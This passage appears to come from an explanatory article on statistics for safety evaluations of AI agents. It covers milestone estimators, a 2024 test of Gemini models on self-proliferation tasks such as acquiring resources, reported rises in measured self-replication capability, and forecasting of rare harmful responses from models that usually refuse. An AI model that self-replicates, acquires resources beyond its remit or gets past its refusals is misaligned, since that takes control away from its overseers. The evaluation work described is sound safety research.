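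Evaluators can make that ceiling more plausible by making the tests easier than real use, for example by giving the agent better tools or useful hints. An overly easy prepared state makes the milestone estimator too high, which helps here because the evaluator needs only an upper limit. Some real states may still be easier than the prepared ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and found that none provided strong grounds for applying its results to real deployments.

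### The 2024 self-proliferation record

The record of four milestones with ten failures each comes from a real evaluation. Phuong and colleagues, who proposed the milestone estimator, tested agents in 2024 on self-proliferation tasks, which involve abilities such as acquiring resources and setting up infrastructure. On the "Implement paper" task, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone.

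According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the original evaluation put the chance of success in one complete trial below 1 in 2,700, the upper end of a one-sided 97.5% Bayesian interval. The calculation first treated every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at each milestone, then updated on the failures. Under that model and starting assumption, the true success rate has a 97.5% probability of being below 1 in 2,700.

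The 97.5% in the reanalysis instead limits how often the method would certify an unsafe agent, whatever the true success rates. It isn't the probability that this agent's risk is below 1%. The reanalysis also covers a budget of attempts, whereas the original result from Phuong and colleagues covers one complete trial and guarantees nothing about repeated attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues don't compare the two limits.

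The reanalysis is also valid only if the test results are independent, the numbers of tests were fixed in advance, and the transport assumption holds. It doesn't show that either Gemini model was safe for 169 attempts, or even for 10.

We also can't learn much about current models from the record. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites AISI results in which measured self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although AISI saw no spontaneous attempts. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed conflicted, but their review covered systems only up to mid-2025.

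### Forecasting the risk instead

An evaluator who can measure very small probabilities can also use forecasting to study rare successes. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each of many queries would produce a harmful response, even when the model usually refused. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so the team fitted a curve to the ten highest in a small sample and extended the curve to a larger sample.

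Forecasts of misuse risk over 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In tests of the single most dangerous query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Unlike a certificate, the forecast has no guaranteed error rate, and it can miss a rare kind of query that is absent from the sample.

The method also needs a probability for each query. For a single response, an evaluator can often calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. The calculation is much harder for a long run, where success also depends on what the tools return and what the agent does next.
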